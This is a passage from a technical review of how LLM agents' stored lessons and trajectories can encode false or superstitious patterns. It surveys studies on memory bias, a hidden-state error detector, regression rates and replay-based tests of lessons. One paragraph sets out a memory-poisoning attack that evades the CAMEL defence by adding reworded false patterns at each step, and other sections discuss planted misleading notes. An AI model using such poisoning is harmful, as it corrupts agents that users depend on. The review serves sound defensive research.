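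Some of the questions also fail to distinguish predicting success from causing it. One is whether a task will succeed, given that the agent went to the fridge first. If the type of task is unknown, an early visit to the fridge is evidence that the task is one agents usually complete. But it would be a mistake to tell an agent with a different task to start at the fridge. The question about spiral exploration is a better test of procedures because it is about what the agent should do.

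### How CAMEL works

Many memory systems convert each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the entries whose vectors are closest to the current task's vector. They can therefore retrieve an entry because it is useful or because the agent wrote it in a similar situation. CAMEL tries to remove the influence of the situation in three ways.

First, it subtracts from each new vector the average of the vectors that the agent has already written in the same step:

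$$\tilde h_m = h_m - \mu^{(s)}.$$

Here $h_m$ is the vector of entry $m$, and $\mu^{(s)}$ is the average for step $s$. A step covers everything the agent writes before its situation changes. Whatever the entries in a step share, such as the room or the type of task, mostly cancels out.

CAMEL also keeps any entry that doesn't duplicate an existing one, regardless of the outcome, so the memory no longer consists only of successes.

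Finally, it reorders the retrieved entries. It looks for directions in which vectors differ much more between steps than within a step, and treats these as reflecting the situation rather than the content. It then moves entries that depend heavily on these directions down the list. The whole correction takes a fraction of a millisecond per operation and needs no extra language model calls.

With A-Mem, CAMEL roughly halved how often the model followed explicit confounding and collider bias, and improved results on ordinary tasks. It helped less with unmeasured confounding, which still misled the model 42.5% of the time. In tests with parts of CAMEL switched off, the subtraction mattered most for explicit confounding, and the reordering mattered most for unmeasured confounding.

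CAMEL changes which lessons the agent sees and in what order, but not their text. If "clear the cache before exporting" is still retrieved, the agent reads the same advice as before. The subtraction could also remove useful context. In the report example, every entry from the episode may concern the same client, and the lesson "send reports as PDF" depends on who the client is. If CAMEL treats the client as background, the lesson could come up more often for the accountant who needs a CSV.

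### A rule tied to "Tuesday"

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* tested models with small memories of worked examples, changing one thing about the next question. In one test, every positive film review in memory had the tag "[!]". The next question then either added the tag to a negative review, to see whether the model would call it positive, or removed it from a positive one. Either change separates the tag from the review's meaning, which isn't possible with the examples in memory because every positive one has the tag.

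The arithmetic case was similar. The new question kept the wording about Tuesday but said to give only the total, without doubling it. The model still doubled 61 to 122, because its memory tied doubling to "Tuesday". In another case, the examples all used the phrase "per dozen" and the new question said "for each dozen". The model reached the correct answer of 10, then multiplied by 12 again.

More examples made the error more likely. On a simpler version of the Tuesday question, the model correctly answered 50 when its memory held one to eight examples, but answered 100 when it held twelve or more. An agent that adds a note about the cache after every export could face the same problem.

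The main purpose of *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* is to detect such errors before the model answers, using a method called FAME. FAME reads the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word. It leaves each of the $N$ stored examples out in turn and reads the state twice, once on the changed question ($a_i$) and once on the question from the omitted example ($b_i$). The average difference is the shift:

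$$d = \frac{(a_1 - b_1) + \dots + (a_N - b_N)}{N}.$$

The size of the shift $d$ isn't enough to identify an error, because some changes to a question should change the answer and others shouldn't. If the tag moves to a negative review, the model's state should move towards "negative", and a lack of movement is a warning sign. If the tag is only removed from a positive review, the state should stay roughly the same.

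The researchers measured how often FAME ranked a randomly chosen false case above a randomly chosen sound one, where guessing would score 50%. FAME scored 76% to 97% in the controlled tests and 72% to 86% on benchmarks of arithmetic, programming and reasoning. The model's confidence in its answer was a much less reliable indicator. On two programming questions, the model was 96% confident both when it followed the memory correctly and when it reverted to an outdated command.

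That outdated command is also an error in the opposite direction. The memory contained the right command for the current version of a program library, but the model ignored it and relied on what it had learned in training. An agent with a correct note that the cache doesn't matter could likewise keep clearing it.

FAME's main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, so they provide little evidence about how often current agents make these mistakes. The method also needs access to a model's internals, and someone has to suspect a particular feature before writing a question that tests it. People would readily suspect "Tuesday" once the doubling looks odd, but they may never suspect a useless step that looks sensible.

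### How closely planted patterns resemble an agent's own

Nakayashiki's lessons are the most realistic in one respect, because the models wrote them without being told to mislead anyone. In the same experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the worse tool in 41.4% of cases when a planted note ordered it to and in 12.5% with its own lesson. Kimi K3 never obeyed the planted note but was misled by its own lessons as often as Gemini was by its own, so tests that used only planted notes would have missed the problem. A model that resists planted instructions can therefore still be misled by what it writes itself, possibly because its own lessons give reasons.

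Planted patterns also tend to be unusually consistent. Every tagged review in the film experiment was positive, and every arithmetic example contained the doubling. An agent's notes about a tool will usually be more mixed, so the false patterns in them should be weaker. But if the agent never breaks a habit, such as clearing the cache before every export, its memory will be as one-sided as the planted examples.

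Plausibility could have the opposite effect on the results. A rule to double a total when the question mentions Tuesday conflicts with the question itself, so a capable model could notice the mistake. Advice to clear the cache doesn't conflict with anything in the task and matches much ordinary troubleshooting advice, so a model that rejects the Tuesday rule every time might still follow the cache lesson.

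Even a pattern with the right causal label can differ from what a real memory would contain. In one shopping example from *The Trap of Trajectory*, products rank highly in a search either because they fit the request or because they are cheap. The benchmark counts it as an error to conclude that a cheap product near the top must fit. But suppose half of all products fit, half are cheap, the two traits are unrelated, and either one is enough for a high ranking. Then only half of the cheap products near the top fit the request, while all of the expensive ones do. A memory of top-ranked products would make cheapness look like a sign of poor fit, the opposite of the error in the benchmark.

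One of the planted patterns probably resembles what agents produce, although the researchers designed it as an attack. To get past CAMEL, an attacker adds one differently worded version of the same false pattern at each step. No step then contains enough copies for the subtraction to remove, and the varied wording also helps the pattern get through the reordering. With A-Mem, this attack reduced accuracy more than any other, though the agent still did better than with no memory. An agent that writes a slightly different note about the cache after each successful export would spread the pattern through its memory in much the same way.

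## Studies of agents that reuse their own lessons over many tasks

Experiments on single lessons show how one note can change one decision, but an agent in regular use may have dozens of its own lessons in its prompt. Several studies from 2026 measured whether these lessons make agents better or worse over hundreds of tasks. Memory usually helped overall, but it also made agents fail at some tasks they could already do.

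### Gain, regression and failures that would have happened anyway

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* evaluates an agent on 821 test tasks, including household chores in a text game, crafting in Minecraft, customer service and errands across everyday apps. The agent attempted each task three times without memory, then three times with each of five memories, all built from the same practice runs.

Let $B_i$ be 1 if the agent solved task $i$ in at least two of its three attempts without memory, and 0 otherwise. Let $M_{i,t}$ be 1 if it solved the task with memory in trial $t$, and 0 otherwise. Then

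$$\text{gain} = P(M_{i,t}=1 \mid B_i=0), \qquad \text{regression} = P(M_{i,t}=0 \mid B_i=1).$$

Gain is how often the agent with memory solves tasks that it usually fails without memory, and regression is how often the agent with memory fails tasks that it usually solves without memory.

The study introduces WikiTrace, a memory that links every lesson to the run it came from. Another of the five memories contains the same lessons without the links. The counts below are averages per trial, summed over all benchmarks.

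| Memory | Average score | Solved, of 172 tasks usually failed | Failed, of 649 tasks usually solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | | |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 66 | 53 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 62 | 64 |
| WikiTrace's lessons, no links | 87.0 | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 113 | 26 |

ExpeL raised the average score by less than a point, but about 126 tasks per trial ended differently from the agent's usual result without memory. Some of these changes were not caused by ExpeL, because an agent's results vary from run to run. For example, an agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 90% chance of solving it in at least two of three attempts, but still has a 20% chance of failing the next one.

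To measure this variation, the researchers ran the agent three more times without memory. Averaged over eight sets of tasks, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. This regression rate was 4.5% with WikiTrace and 6.5% with WikiTrace's lessons alone. With the three older memories, the rate was about as high as without memory, or higher.

We should therefore expect a regression of 9.7% from a memory that has no effect. WikiTrace's lower figure suggests that it prevented more failures than it caused, though it may still have caused some.

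### What went wrong in 355 failures

The researchers then looked for failures caused by memory. They took the tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory and collected the 355 runs, across all five memories, in which the agent failed one of these tasks with memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run without memory and identified the first turn where the two diverged in a way that led to the failure. It could attribute the failure to a lesson only if the agent's reasoning referred to the lesson or the agent's actions followed the lesson's steps.

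| Cause, according to the judge | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | 20% |
| The lesson was sound, but the task was outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| The agent misread or stretched a sound lesson | 45 | 13% |
| The agent followed a sound lesson when memory held a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to any lesson | 171 | 48% |

The judge traced 52% of the failures to a lesson. In one of them, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp, which requires holding the vase while the lamp is on. A rule from ExpeL wrongly stated that having the object beside the lit lamp was also enough. In one of the successful runs behind the rule, the lamp was on with a pencil beside it for several turns, and the game ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. The rule is a false belief but not a superstition, because it makes the agent leave out a necessary step rather than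 add an unnecessary one.

In another failure, the agent clearly misgeneralised a lesson. A friend had texted the user to ask for an online order and a payment request. The agent did both, then texted the friend a confirmation, citing a lesson about contacts who ask for information. The test allowed no new text messages, so the agent failed. Most people would find that text harmless or even polite, so the failure is partly due to the benchmark's strictness.

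Successful runs can also produce wrong lessons. In this study, both ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory learned only from successes, but the judge blamed a wrong lesson for 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures and only 2 of Agent Workflow Memory's 68. This is possibly because ExpeL writes general rules, while Agent Workflow Memory saves routines made of steps that worked, though those routines could still contain many idle steps.

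The 52% is also less certain than it looks, because the judge relies on what the agent wrote. An agent can cite a lesson in a run that would have failed anyway, or be influenced by a lesson it never mentions. In a related task from the same study, models judged how the agent had used the evidence behind a lesson, and two of them agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Repeating a failed run several times with and without the suspect lesson would give better evidence.

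### Letting the agent check a lesson against its source

WikiTrace stores each lesson with the full trajectory of its source run and a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent sees every lesson at the start and can open the files behind each one. It is prompted to open them when a lesson lacks a detail it needs, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

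In one Minecraft task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a crafting procedure that another lesson recommended. With WikiTrace, the agent followed a link to a successful run, saw that the procedure worked, and finished the task. With the same lessons but no links, it followed the wrong lesson and failed.

The links added 3.2 points to the average score and about 17% to the cost per task. The researchers attribute the improvement to the agent's access to the source runs, but WikiTrace's prompt was also the only one that asked the agent to check doubtful lessons. On the text-based games, WikiTrace scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher even in runs where the agent opened no source, and the agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent more sceptical. Testing a version with the new instructions but no files would help separate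 the two explanations.

In the report example, a link to the source run would help with the lesson "send reports as PDF", because the run shows which client wanted a PDF. It would help much less with "clear the cache before exporting", because the run shows the agent clearing the cache and then exporting successfully, which looks like support for the lesson.

The study also has some of the most direct evidence on whether failed runs are worth learning from. On the crafting and science tasks, lessons from failed runs alone led to higher scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both was best. But without links, regression was highest when all the lessons came from failed runs, at 9.3% on crafting and 9.4% on science. Links reduced it to 7.1% and 8.9%. The study didn't separate lessons about what went wrong in a failed run from lessons about what went right.

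Lessons from mistakes can also last. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested whether an agent that corrected a mistake had learned something or was just lucky on its second try. With Self-Direction, a method that saves a lesson from each repair, 76.9% of repairs still worked the next time the agent attempted the task, and 67.3% worked the time after that. For an agent that simply retried, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. The agents repeated the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the lessons carry over to different ones.

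When a system merges its lessons, it can easily lose the record of where they came from. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM has deployed in its own products. The system combines similar lessons into guidelines and records how many lessons went into each. The researchers found that merging had silently dropped the record of the lessons' origins, and that one guideline with a high count had backfired. A high count can just mean that the agent repeated the same habit in many runs.

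### How a deleted rule can come back

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a way that a wrong rule can persist after being deleted.

1. Store: a model writes "clear the cache before exporting".
2. Act: the agent reads the rule and clears the cache in every later run.
3. Delete: a developer removes the rule but keeps the trajectories.
4. Infer: the model looks for lessons in those trajectories, sees the agent clearing the cache before every successful export, and writes the rule again.

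Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". Their remedy, "anti-persistence", is to keep trajectories and outcomes but no written rules. For each new task, the system either shows the agent similar past runs or has a model write temporary advice based on them. It chooses between the two based on how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards any advice after the task.

They compared this with three other memories on household tasks, online shopping and school science, using three openly available models. Each memory went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the agent attempted a separate set of test tasks, which didn't change its memory. The table shows each memory's success rate after the last round, averaged over all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

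| What the agent keeps | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Written rules | 49.0% |
| Written rules and trajectories | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

Rules did worse than trajectories in seven of the nine combinations, and the differences in the other two were within the noise. A more direct test changed only whether the system discarded its temporary advice or saved it for later. Discarding it raised the success rate by 28.0 and 12.3 percentage points on two benchmarks with Llama 4 Scout, and by 3.3 and 6.7 points with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

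*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an even clearer example of written rules causing harm. GPT-5.4 solved a set of 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from correct solutions to the same puzzles, and with those lessons in memory it failed 46% of the puzzles. Since none of the lessons came from failed runs, the harm must have come from turning good solutions into general advice or from applying that advice.

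### Results that count against the thesis

The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates the paper's results. Written rules did better than no memory in all nine combinations. With Gemma 4 on science tasks, keeping both rules and trajectories scored 56.3%, slightly higher than anti-persistence at 54.1%.

When GPT-5.5 screened new rules before the system stored them, success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to anti-persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so rules that improve one memory can make another less effective.

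In a separate test on 30 tasks with everyday apps, the agent solved 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. Correct rules therefore helped far more than incorrect rules hurt. However, GPT-5.5 wrote both sets for the experiment, so they may not resemble rules an agent would learn.

Stored rules may also do less harm to stronger models. Jayaram and colleagues found that a strong model kept improving as they added guidelines, and concluded that the right amount of memory depends on the model.

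None of these comparisons shows that errors in saved advice lead to errors in new advice. Saved advice could lower success simply because it fits later tasks badly. To check whether harmful rules led to more harmful rules, Wang and colleagues traced which rules were in the agent's prompt during the runs that produced new ones. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower in test runs that retrieved it than in runs that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules produced with a flagged rule in the prompt were themselves flagged more often, by as much as 55 percentage points.

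This is weak evidence, partly because a rule needed only three test runs to be eligible for a flag. If a rule has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time, there is a 50% chance that it succeeds at most once in three runs, which would be enough for a flag. Task difficulty could also explain the whole pattern, since rules about difficult tasks will appear in more failed runs and lead to more rules about the same tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is observational, and they give neither the number of rules in each group nor a usable measure of uncertainty.

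An agent could still plausibly repeat past errors even if the system never stores its advice as permanent rules. If every stored trajectory includes clearing the cache unnecessarily, the model can put that step into its temporary advice every time, and the agent would keep following the superstition.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In the MIT study *Is this machine playing?*, agents wrote notes without having any task. The researchers put thirteen copies of an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each copy spent thirty hours there, doing whatever it chose. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, but its notes remained.

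The researchers then gave each agent four goals and an hour for each goal, and compared the results with those of thirteen new agents that had no notes. The experienced agents did better on three of the four goals.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of notes | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the island's highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
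| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same as new agents | About the same as experienced agents |

On the last goal, two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any new agent's. The researchers suspected that false notes were the cause and examined agent 7, one of the weakest builders. It had written in its notes that the command for placing blocks, which in fact works well, couldn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead.

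The researchers copied agent 7 and erased every mention of this belief from the copy's notes. They ran both versions five times each, and the edited copy built significantly taller towers. Because the two versions differed only in their notes, this is much better evidence of harm than a judge's reading of a log. But all ten runs used versions of one agent's notes, so they don't show how often agents pick up beliefs like this.

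The same method showed how valuable true notes can be. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes. Without its notes on this, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its results on the other goals stayed the same.

Agent 1's notes on throwing while jumping both helped and hurt. The technique sends a block much higher, and a copy of the agent with the notes erased took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the highest point, rather than 60 seconds. But when any method was allowed, the copy got more objects onto that point, probably because it went back to carrying and placing them. The notes were true, but the agent seems to have used them where a slower method was more reliable, which makes this a misgeneralised lesson.

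Agent 7's belief is harder to classify because the experiment shows that the belief did harm, but not how it began. It could have started with failed attempts at placing. In another run, a new agent found that placing a block failed at one height but worked slightly higher up. An agent that gave up after the first failure might well conclude that placing doesn't work, which would be a case of the hot stove effect. If agent 7 had instead thrown a block onto a tower by luck and credited throwing for the success, the belief would be closer to superstition.

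Some agents corrected their own false notes. One had recorded that the rock couldn't be placed, but later tried again from higher up and succeeded. Another recorded a long run of juggling two blocks, then noticed it had supposedly completed 50 rounds in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It realised it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go, and cancelled the record. Both corrections depended on the agent trying again, so a note that discourages another try, like agent 7's, is less likely to be corrected this way.

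### Notes that outvote the truth

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent keeps adding its own answers to its memory. The memory began with ten notes about a figure for a fictional company, nine of which had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight notes picked at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the memory. The system never deleted anything.

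The runs rarely ended with an even mix of true and false notes. In 220 runs with five models, false notes took over in 173 and true notes in 39, leaving only 8 in between. If $f$ is the share of false notes, $\gamma(f)$ the probability that the model writes another false one, and $n$ the number of notes including the new one, the share changes on average by

$$\Delta f = \frac{\gamma(f)-f}{n}.$$

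Suppose 12 of 20 notes (60%) are false. Adding one more note raises the false share by about 1.4 points on average if the model writes a false note 90% of the time, and lowers it by about one point if the model does so 40% of the time. Models copied a false figure more often when more of the notes they read contained it, which pushed runs towards having either all false notes or none.

A common safeguard, storing an answer only if it agreed with the majority, made this worse. The false share reached about 99% with every model because the majority was already false. Labels showing where a note came from made no difference unless they were related to whether the note was true. This fits WikiTrace's results, since WikiTrace also lets the agent read the evidence behind the label.

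False notes took over in 47% of runs without verified notes. When the researchers added a fixed number of verified notes, that fell to between 20% and 40%, depending on when they added them. A verified note added early has more influence because it makes up one eleventh of a store that had ten notes, but less than a hundredth of one that had 150.

The exact figures won't carry over to other systems. Most agent memories retrieve notes by similarity, not at random, and when Chen and colleagues switched to similarity retrieval, the takeover rate changed by 50 percentage points in one condition. They also planted the original errors, and all the notes were about facts. Procedures could be harder to correct, because an agent's memory can fill up with true notes that all support a superstition.

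### How many of these harms are superstitions

Misgeneralised lessons are the easiest harm to identify. They include the 41 failures in which the agent used a sound lesson outside its scope, and some of the 45 failures in which it misread or stretched a lesson are similar. *The Memory Trap* (2026) distinguishes these errors by when they happen. A model can write a note that is too broad, such as by turning "go ahead, no need to check with me" into a general rule never to ask for confirmation. Or the note can keep its original scope, but the agent infers a broader rule when reading it. Adding "for this client" to a lesson should help with the first error but may not prevent the second.

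Most of the 70 failures blamed on wrong lessons are unclassified, because the judge's category includes both false facts and harmful procedures. The rules in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the lessons that hurt GPT-5.4's performance on puzzles, and the IBM guideline that backfired are also unclassified. For most of these, we know that performance fell but not what was wrong with the individual lessons.

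Auditing failures is also a poor way to find superstitions, because a step with a $\Delta$ of zero doesn't change whether a run succeeds and so never shows up as the cause of a failure. The exception is a step that uses up limited time. In a science task described in the instructions for WikiTrace's judge, a lesson to interpret a light bulb's behaviour "with caution" made the agent keep looking for faults in a circuit after it had the right reading, until time ran out.

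*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives an example, invented as an illustration rather than observed, that comes close to superstition. An agent tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The advice is useless, but it is a wrong diagnosis of a failure rather than a superstitious procedure, because reordering has never accompanied a success.

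None of the harms in these studies can be clearly traced to a substep that went well in a failed episode. The wrong Minecraft lesson came from a failed run, but it ruled out a valid procedure rather than preserving a useless one. This doesn't show that such harms are rare, because none of the studies was designed to count them. WikiTrace comes closest to allowing a count, since it records each lesson's source run and whether that run succeeded. It would also need to record which steps the lesson was based on, whether they achieved their immediate aim, and what happened when the agent left them out.

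## Tests of a lesson before it is stored

A trajectory records what happened with a step in place, but not what would have happened without it. A system can find out by rerunning part of the task before it stores a lesson. Researchers have built most of the methods needed for this, many of them in 2026, but mainly to debug agents or shorten code. The table lists these methods in order. "Established" means someone has built and tested the method with AI agents.

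| Test | Problem it can reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write the lesson as a claim with a condition, an action, an expected effect and a check | The lesson is too vague to test | Established |
| Repeat the run unchanged | The restored environment behaves differently from the original | Established |
| Keep, remove and replace the step | The step is idle, or something else about it helped | Removing and replacing are established; using all three arms to screen a lesson is proposed here |
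| Repair the episode's fatal mistake and compare again | The step helps its substep but not the task | Proposed here |
| Try the lesson where its condition doesn't hold | The lesson is too broad | Established |

### Writing the lesson as a claim

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), the fullest existing system for testing lessons before storing them. A model first writes each lesson in four parts. In one example, the condition is that the user wants a round-trip flight and gives the places and dates. The action is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a search that contains both dates, and the check is a program that inspects the booking database.

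The cache lesson is harder to write this way. Its condition is that the agent is about to export a report, and its action is to clear the browser's cache. For the expected effect, the model has to name something the task needs, such as "more exports contain every figure", which a program can check against the database. "The cache is empty" would be true every time, whether or not clearing the cache helped the export.

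Claims about the environment, such as "The dashboard cannot produce PDFs", don't need a replay, because the agent can simply look.

### The keep, remove and replace test

To test a step, the system restores the environment to its state just before that step and lets the agent continue in three ways:

- Keep: the agent repeats the original step.
- Remove: the agent skips the step.
- Replace: the agent does something neutral that takes about as long, such as waiting.

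The system runs each arm several times and compares the success rates. The success rate with the step kept minus the rate with it removed estimates $\Delta$, the step's counterfactual credit, from actual runs instead of a model's guess.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a similar comparison to test whether changing one action would have rescued a failed run. They restore the state before step $t$, substitute a new action $a'$, and let the same agent continue $k=5$ times. Then they subtract the success rate of five runs that repeat the original action $a_t$:

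$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes with } a'}{k} - \frac{\text{successes with } a_t}{k}.$$

Canale and Soulis need the repeats of the original action because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try with no help. While choosing test cases, they took 143 runs and had the agent repeat its own action five times in each. In 40 of those runs, the outcome changed in at least two of the five repeats. Comparing the original recording with a single new run that omits the step would therefore often give the wrong answer.

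The replace arm covers another possibility, that clearing the cache helps by giving the server time to finish preparing the report. The table gives invented success rates and what one might infer from them.

| Keep | Remove | Replace with a ten-second wait | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Clearing the cache is idle |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | Clearing the cache helps |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | The pause helps and the cache doesn't matter |
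| 80% | 95% | 95% | Clearing the cache does harm |

In the third row, a test without the replace arm would support the cache lesson, although the right lesson is to wait.

The closest existing tool is part of *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a system in which one model improves another agent's prompts and tools. The tool replays a recorded failure to see whether it happens again, then removes or replaces a suspected step and replays the rest. When a model could only read the records of 1,354 runs that had failed after the researchers planted a fault, it included the right type of fault in its list of suspects 98.7% of the time, but named the exact step only 36.9% of the time. Reading is therefore a reasonable way to choose which steps to test, but it can't replace the tests.

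In the same study, the median successful coding run still solved its task when the researchers replayed only 4 of its 127 recorded steps. The other 123 may still have mattered, because the agent continued on its own after the last replayed step and could redo whatever was missing. A removal test has the same weakness unless the system stops the agent from clearing the cache later in the run, or at least records when it does.

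Steps also depend on each other, as the detour to the bathroom in *TrajEvolve* showed. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) handles this in code by removing groups of edits first, then smaller groups, then single edits, and rerunning the software's tests each time. In one repair to the Linux kernel, an agent had changed 21 lines, of which only three were necessary. Asking agents to shorten their own repairs was less reliable, and in 3.8% to 44.9% of cases the result behaved differently or was longer than before. TRIM can still remove a necessary edit if no test covers what that edit does.

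No practical method finds every unnecessary combination of steps. In classical planning, a plan is "perfectly justified" if it contains no redundant group of actions. Deciding whether a plan meets this standard is NP-complete, according to *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), so the work can grow very quickly with the length of the plan. *ACPBench* (2024) notes that checking single actions or neighbouring pairs is much faster. For a short office procedure, testing groups of steps that belong together and then single steps should find most of the unnecessary ones.

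### Making sure the replay is faithful

All three arms must start from the same state, which is hard to arrange. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The saved copies had identical hashes (short fingerprints of the data), but the restored runs still differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies didn't include the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Restoring that position too removed all the differences.

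Comparing the restored runs only with each other would have missed the problem, because they agreed in all 24 states. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the scripted agent kept retrying and always ended with the same result. A system should therefore first repeat the original run unchanged and compare the repeat with the live run step by step. If the random failures can't be matched, the arms can still be compared fairly, but only on average over many runs.

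In a controlled setting, replay can be reliable and take little time and compute. *StatePortal* (2026), which tests interactive software, replayed saved checkpoints 1,361 times without calling a model. The replays reproduced the original verdict 98.9% of the time and took a median of 0.4 seconds. For the coding agents in *RippleCP* (2026), saving a checkpoint took about 4 seconds and restoring one about 10, but the checkpoints didn't include running processes or tool sessions. On the dashboard, such a checkpoint could leave the agent logged out, and the export would then fail in every arm.

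Live websites are less predictable. *SecondChance* (2026) checks every restored state before the model acts, and treats a result as unverified if it depends on something that changed during a replay, such as the response to a network command. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, retries a failed replay up to three times and then excludes the case. This is reasonable, but the exclusions could bias a comparison if one arm is harder to replay than the others.

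### Whether the substep helps the task

A procedure can pass every intermediate check and still fail the task. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot's program one step at a time, resetting a simulated scene and replaying the accepted steps before each new one. In one task, the robot found no object labelled "tomato sauce", so it used a bottle instead and passed the checks on all eight steps. The task failed because it needed the can. The CSV export in the report episode was a similar mistake.

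Testing a step by removing it is also harder in a failed episode than in a successful one, because the task fails either way. In the report episode, the agent sends a CSV and fails whether or not it logs in, so even the login looks unnecessary. The system first has to correct the fatal mistake, in this case by exporting a PDF, and then compare runs with and without the login.

With the rates used earlier, the repaired task succeeds 70% of the time with the login and never without it, while clearing the cache makes no difference.

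This only works if someone knows what the fatal mistake was. Otherwise, the system can still test whether a step helps the export, but the lesson should say only that the step helps produce a complete file, not that it will satisfy the client. Another way to get a task that can succeed is to relabel the episode and run the new task from scratch, as BREW does.

### How many runs a test needs

One success proves very little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a step helps, based on what we know beforehand. If it helps, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with it, and if it is idle, 60% of the time. After one success, the chance that the step helps is

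$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 27\%.$$

Raising this above 80% would take seven successes in a row, while a single failure at the start would lower it from 20% to about 6%. The calculation also makes the favorable assumption that we know the agent would succeed 60% of the time without the step, which an agent that always clears the cache doesn't know.

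A comparison between two arms needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from luck. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula for the number of runs in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless step has a 5% chance of appearing to help or hurt. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference.

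| Success without the step | Success with the step | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | About 36 |
| 60% | 70% | About 353 |
| 99% | 100% | About 780 |

Large effects are therefore practical to test, especially in a simulator, while small ones usually aren't. Matching the random conditions reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose a step would turn failure into success in 30% of states and never do the reverse. If both runs in each pair face exactly the same conditions, including the agent's own random choices, 25 pairs give 80% power, which takes 50 runs instead of 72.

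The last row of the table is like a case where the agent opens an attachment as a precaution and one file in a hundred is damaged. A system can test this precaution by deliberately damaging a file and seeing whether the agent notices, instead of running the task more than 1,500 times. The test shows whether the precaution works when it is needed, and the damage rate is how often it is needed.

Testing many steps also raises the risk of a false positive. If a system tests 20 steps that have no effect at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to help. A step that looks useful should therefore pass again on new runs. VERSE applies a simple version of this rule by counting a task as fixed only if it passes twice. The rule seems justified, since Wang and colleagues found that half of the changes in validation results between rounds disappeared when they reran the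 task.

Their records also show that plausible fixes are often wrong. A draft change fixed a failing task it targeted in only 17 of 170 tests. When the improving model could write lessons into its own instructions but not test its changes, no later version beat the starting one on validation tasks. When it could also test its changes, the final agent solved 41.1% of test tasks, up from 34.0% at the start. But a version with neither ability reached 39.2%, and one with only the tests reached 39.8%. Testing therefore seems to have mattered mainly when the model was also writing its own lessons. Each figure comes from a single sequence of improvements, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

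### Trying the lesson where its condition fails

A step can pass all these tests and still become a bad lesson, because the tests replay the case it came from. In a preliminary study of this problem, Tang and colleagues had agents write ordinary free-form lessons, then tested each one on four groups of tasks: the original, similar tasks that should benefit, tasks that look similar but need different behaviour, and tasks the agent could already solve.

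Many lessons helped on similar tasks and did harm where they didn't apply. Broad lessons with no stated condition did the most harm. Narrowing a lesson's condition often reduced the harm and kept much of the benefit. Errors built up as the agents added more lessons, especially when a lesson only had to improve its source episode to be stored.

FGSE builds these findings into a rule for storing lessons. It adds the lesson $h$ to the agent's memory temporarily and measures the change in score on each test task, or probe:

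$$\Delta_h(x) = J(\text{agent with } h, x) - J(\text{agent without } h, x).$$

Here $J$ is the average score, from 0 to 1, that an automatic check gives on probe $x$. There are three sets of probes.

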